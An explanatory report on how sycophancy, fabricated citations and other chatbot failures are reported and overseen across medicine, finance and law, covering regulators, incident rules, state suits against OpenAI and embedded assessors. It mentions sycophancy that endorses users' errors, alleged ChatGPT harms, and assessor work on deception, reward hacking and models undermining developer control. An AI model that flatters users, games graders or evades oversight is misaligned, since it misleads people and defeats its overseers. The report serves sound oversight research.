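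The study's comparison between areas of use is more informative. The researchers measured whether each type of failure appeared in an area more often than its overall frequency would predict. Of the ten most common areas, software development had the strongest association with visible failure. Its users are often experts and can usually tell quickly whether code works. Confident wrong answers were more closely associated with areas that involve factual knowledge, and answers to the wrong question with creative writing. The method can exaggerate differences between areas, and the contrasts were weaker when the researchers compared simple proportions.

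A programmer can easily check AI output by running the code, and a judge can do so by looking up the cited cases. Both have a reason to check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a symptom is serious usually has no comparable way to check the answer. The sectors with the fewest visible failures may therefore be the ones where mistakes are hardest to notice. The ten areas in Potts and Sudhof's study don't include medicine, finance or law, so it can't show how large this effect is in those sectors.

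Unlike incident databases, logs also include successful conversations, which let researchers calculate a failure rate, and the user's exact words, which let them rerun a question to test for sycophancy. But a log usually ends before any harm occurs, so researchers may learn that a chatbot gave someone the wrong dose but not whether the person took it.

Researchers could build the missing table of causes by sector by combining the two kinds of record. They could draw equal random samples of medical, financial and legal conversations, have professionals in each field mark the errors, and rerun each failed question with the user's opinion removed. If the errors disappeared equally often in all three sectors, that would be much better evidence of shared sycophancy than any count of news reports.

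## What sector regulators can and cannot see

Regulators can demand information that never appears in the news or an incident database. But medicine, finance and law have separate regulators, who could all receive complaints about the same fault in a widely used model without realizing that the complaints are related.

### The argument that regulators will miss shared causes

The argument has four premises:

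1. Some AI failures have causes that several sectors share.
2. Each regulator sees only its own sector, and mostly oversees the firms that use AI models rather than those that build them.
3. A pattern split between regulators looks small or local to each of them.
4. A body that saw every sector would find the pattern sooner.

At least some causes of failure seem to be shared across sectors. Preference training can make a model too agreeable before any hospital or bank receives it, and in experiments, models trained on bad medical advice also gave bad advice about money. Other faults begin in one sector's product. For example, fine-tuning for finance taught a small model to make up amounts of money.

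Sector regulators can miss a failure when reports of it are split between them. Suppose the regulators of medicine, finance and law each investigate when they receive 10 reports of one kind of failure in a month. If they receive 6, 7 and 5 reports of chatbots agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, none of them investigates, although there were 18 reports in total.

A joint body would need a higher threshold than the regulators' 10, because it would receive the ordinary reports from all three sectors. If each regulator normally receives two such reports a month, the joint body would receive six, and would get 10 or more by chance in about one month in 12. With a threshold of 18, it would have fewer false alarms than the three regulators have between them, and would still have acted in June. The table shows how likely regulators are to notice, in any one month, a fault that adds an average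 of 12 reports under each arrangement, assuming that reports arrive independently.

| Where the 12 extra reports arise | At least one regulator reaches 10 | The joint body reaches 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Four in each sector | 23% | 53% |
| All in one sector | 89% | 53% |

Pooling reports makes it easier to find a fault that affects every sector. A joint body would also have to watch each sector's total, because a fault in only one sector is harder to find in the combined total.

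The example also assumes that someone recognises the 18 reports as the same kind of failure. A medical regulator might file its six under wrong diagnosis, a financial regulator might file its seven under unsuitable advice, and a court might blame the five on lawyers who failed to check their work. Even a body that received all the reports could then miss the pattern.

### What current rules require people to report

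These are some of the main duties to report AI failures, or complaints that might involve them. FINRA is the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | What the report contains about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) device reporting | Device manufacturers | Deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, and malfunctions likely to cause them | Codes for what the manufacturer's investigation found |
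| FINRA complaint reporting | Brokers | Quarterly summaries of written customer complaints | The type of complaint and product |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the system | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | A likely cause at first, and the root cause in the final report |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable general models that sign it | Serious incidents | The chain of events and a root cause analysis |
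| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A short description of the incident |

The FDA's system records causes and near-harms, which makes it better than most public databases. However, much of the AI that people use for medicine isn't legally a medical device. Whether software counts as one depends largely on what the company sells it for, so a general chatbot usually doesn't count, even if patients use it to diagnose themselves. Since 2016, US law has also excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

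The FDA may hear about a device that misreads a scan but not about a chatbot that agrees with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Even when the software is a device, its manufacturer may have built it on another company's model. The manufacturer can test its own instructions and data, but it usually can't inspect how that company trained the model. When it investigates a failure, it may therefore find that the model gave a wrong answer without finding out why.

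In US courts, nobody has a general duty to report AI fabrications. A judge usually finds out because someone looks up a citation. Federal court rules make lawyers responsible for the legal claims they sign, and the American Bar Association said in a 2024 opinion that they must check AI output as carefully as the task requires. Judges are therefore likely to explain in their decisions what the lawyer did wrong. The model's developer is not a party to the case, so the judge has little reason to ask how the company trained the model, and may never learn which model the lawyer used. Bar associations cannot discipline people who represent themselves, and most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve such people.

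### Banks and brokers

US bank supervisors rely heavily on examiners, who inspect banks and ask for documents. The supervisors' guidance on AI changed twice in 2026. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced guidance on model risk from 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Model risk is the risk of loss from a faulty or misused model, such as a credit-scoring formula.

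Banking regulators' new guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not its chatbot, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) reports. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and one of the agencies says it sets no enforceable standards.

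On November 4, the OCC partly filled this gap for national banks by announcing a framework for examining how banks use "super intelligence" in ordinary business (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. Its 16 components include vendor risk, testing, performance monitoring and reporting (OCC, framework document, 2026).

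*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies are the main supervisors of about 79% of US banks, and that in September the agencies' umbrella group published its own set of questions, documents and risk levels for examiners. Even within banking, some supervisors could therefore find a fault in a chatbot that others miss.

In banking, regulators can see beyond the firms that use AI, because the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal supervisors examine outside companies that perform certain services for banks. But their concern is the service the bank receives, and a bank examiner has no reason to ask what the same model tells patients. Guidance on how banks should manage suppliers was still a proposal in November 2026, when four agencies extended the public comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment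 period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

Securities regulators have mostly relied on older rules. FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI. In June 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive software. If a broker's chatbot endorses a customer's reckless plan, FINRA will probably receive the customer's complaint as one about unsuitable advice. That fairly describes the harm but doesn't show that the chatbot agreed because the customer seemed keen.

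### AI laws that cover several sectors

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering every sector, but it leaves much of the oversight to sector regulators. National financial supervisors oversee the high-risk systems that banks use in financial services. If an AI medical device injures someone, the manufacturer reports the injury under medical device law, and its reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights. The high-risk category includes software that assesses whether a person can repay a loan or helps judges research the law, but it does not include a law firm's drafting tool.

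The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing most of them until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028.

Developers of the most capable general models must separately report serious incidents in any sector to the Commission's AI Office, which is probably the closest equivalent to the joint body in the example. A 2025 draft of the EU code of practice required developers to describe the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root cause, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the EU had not described how to do the analysis or what information to use. The final code kept both requirements.

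The definition of a serious incident limits what the AI Office will learn about, because an incident must involve a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The definition excludes near misses, and it could also exclude an update that makes a model give slightly worse advice to millions of people, if no single person suffers serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers want companies to report every incident because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total.

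California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply directly to developers, but they cover even fewer of the failures that matter here. Both use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
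- a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

These laws require developers to report only extraordinary harms, so they would not cover a chatbot that endorsed thousands of foolish investments or invented a citation in every legal brief. Sector regulators may learn about such ordinary harms from the firms that use AI, but an ordinary failure in a widely used model can still go unreported by both firms and developers.

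The UK has relied more openly on sector regulators. A 2023 government white paper asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, within their own areas. Four regulators, including those for financial conduct and data protection, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but the medicines and legal regulators are not members.

Since January 2025, the UK Treasury has been able to designate suppliers that the financial system critically depends on. Financial regulators can then oversee those suppliers directly. This could allow a sector regulator to supervise an AI developer, though only for the services the developer provides to finance.

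### What sector regulators do better

Even if sector regulators miss some causes of failure that sectors share, a general AI regulator could be worse at preventing harm. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure banks' systems operate safely.

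Sector regulators know what counts as harm in their own sector, and the same behaviour can be harmful in one sector but not in another. Reporting a client's suspicious conduct may be right for a bank's AI assistant but wrong for a defence lawyer's. A general regulator that saw only that a model had disclosed information would have to learn both professions' rules to tell which disclosure was a failure.

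Sector regulators can also check answers that an outsider might misjudge. A pharmacist can tell whether an unusual dose suits a patient with kidney failure. A lawyer with a full case library could have confirmed that the appeals case HalluHard's automated judge rejected was real.

Failures with the same cause may also need different remedies in different sectors. Web search removed a much larger share of Claude Opus 4.5's unsupported medical claims than of its legal ones. Even if both kinds of claim come from the same tendency to fill gaps, a rule requiring web search would help patients much more than litigants. Lawyers might benefit more from a rule requiring someone to open every cited case.

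Regulators can often prevent harm without knowing its cause. A hospital that makes a pharmacist check every dose will catch many wrong ones, whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge, failed to apply it or agreed too readily with the doctor. This is the strongest reason to doubt that it matters much if regulators miss a cause shared across sectors. But the checks have to exist in every sector and work every time, whereas a developer that repairs the model helps every customer at once. Some mistakes are also hard for any checker to catch, such as a legal memo that accurately repeats a client's mistaken theory.

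Human reports remain valuable even where companies monitor their systems automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Doctors, bank staff and lawyers are well placed to report problems, and they are more likely to know their own regulator than a new AI office.

### The state suits against OpenAI

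When people use a chatbot at home, no hospital, bank or law firm is involved, so sector regulators may have no licensed firm to inspect. Consumer protection law covers the chatbot whatever the user asks about. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, stresses in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law exempts AI.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, filing its complaint on June 1 (Florida Attorney General, 2026). Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demanded details of ChatGPT's sycophancy, along with records on health data and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Sycophancy could be a shared cause of alignment failures in medicine, finance and law.

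On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. A medical regulator would see only the medical advice, and might not connect it with a delusion or an attack.

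These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built in protections, especially for younger users. The link to agreeableness also needs proof for each kind of harm, since a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice simply because it lacks the right information. Rerunning the questions without the user's beliefs would help distinguish between these two causes.

The state lawsuits against OpenAI could address a shared cause of failures across sectors more directly than most sector rules can. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT itself, as well as penalties and damages. If a court ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable, its answers about money and legal disputes might also improve, although the suits focus on other harms.

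An order would bind only OpenAI, but a settlement can still influence competitors. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which agreed to new child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement in August and then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Consumer law is also limited because its main concern here is whether OpenAI misled the public, and a hospital that buys a model under a negotiated contract is in a very different position from a teenager using a free chatbot.

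The subpoena also casts some doubt on whether a regulator covering every sector would find problems sooner. It came more than a year after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had recognised that problem within days because it saw how the model behaved across all its users. A general regulator that waits for complaints could easily be slower than a developer that looks at conversations. How soon anyone finds a shared cause probably depends as much on access to those conversations as on how many sectors a regulator covers.

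### Joint analysis and root-cause reporting

Sector regulators could keep their present jobs and still pool what they learn. Such a system might work like this:

1. Sector regulators collect reports, including near misses, and ask professionals to decide whether the AI's answer was wrong.
2. Each report names the underlying model and its version, and includes the conversation and the deploying firm's instructions to the model.
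3. A joint team compares reports from different sectors by model and type of failure.
4. When the team finds a pattern, the developer investigates and reports the likely cause.
5. Sector regulators choose remedies for the firms they oversee.

The name of the model involved in each report may be more useful than the number of reports. Suppose that 16 of the 18 reports in the earlier example involve one model, which handles half of all conversations in each sector. If that model were no worse than its competitors, the chance of it accounting for 16 or more reports would be less than 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that people ask each model equally difficult questions, which the joint team would have to check.

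Existing forms might not reveal this pattern. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template focuses on the specific product, identified by details such as its EU database number and software version. Three products built on one model would have three different numbers. The OECD's proposed form collects more information about how people were using the system, while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US think tank, would also require technical documents about the model.

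The forms also differ in their questions about causes. The Commission begins with open questions such as "What is the likely cause?" The OECD asks whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and lists possibilities including overreliance, misuse and human error. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. A developer could truthfully reply that the model gave an incorrect answer, and the joint team would learn nothing new.

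*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a more useful way to divide up an investigation. It borrows from methods that aviation and other industries use to trace an accident through a chain of causes, and sorts the causes of AI incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** come from development and design, including training data, training methods and standing instructions.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use, including the task, the tools and the information available.
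- **Cognitive errors** are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

A bank's assistant might wrongly tell a customer that an early withdrawal carries no penalty. The cause could be a contextual factor, such as an old contract in the bank's database, which the bank and its supervisor can find. It could be a cognitive error, such as misreading the right contract, which might show up in the assistant's activity log. Or it could be a system factor, such as training that taught the model to agree with customers who sound certain. A system factor could affect a hospital too, but only the developer has the records needed to confirm that training was the cause.

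The paper therefore recommends that developers and deploying firms keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give investigators access on request. This would be hard in the three sectors because logged conversations may contain medical histories, account details or a client's confidential instructions to a lawyer. Removing names does not always protect this information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. The joint team might have to send its test questions to each firm instead of collecting the conversations itself.

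### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outsiders examine evidence that sector regulators rarely see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, because it can't publish everything relevant to safety.

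*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

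Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. METR may have similar access, but it lacks their authority. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't choose a different examiner. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, can't order the company to change a model, and has no general right to enter other developers' offices.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors, and their tasks include several that bear on shared causes:

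| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

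The reviews are short. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lasts six weeks. A resident bank examiner would normally stay at a bank for much longer and could compare one year's practices with the next.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive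 conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Limits on publication may matter as much as limits on access. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

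The GPT-4o update shows why talking to employees is important. The best warning came from expert testers rather than the formal tests, so an outside assessor who saw only test results would probably have approved the update too.

The assessors mainly study loss of control and misbehaviour in training, rather than advice to patients, investors or litigants. They might discover that a model has learned to give whatever answers its grader rewards, but not find out whether this harms patients. A medical regulator might see the harm without knowing about the problem in training. Public reports will help regulators only if someone connects the training findings to the harm.

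Sector regulators could help connect failures across medicine, finance and law by giving assessors the questions on which a model failed, with personal details removed. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR can test versions of a model saved at different stages of training. If it put the failed medical, financial and legal questions to each version, it could see whether all three kinds of failure appeared at the same stage. That would narrow the search for a cause to one part of the training and give the developer a specific change to explain, though it would not prove that the failures had a common cause.
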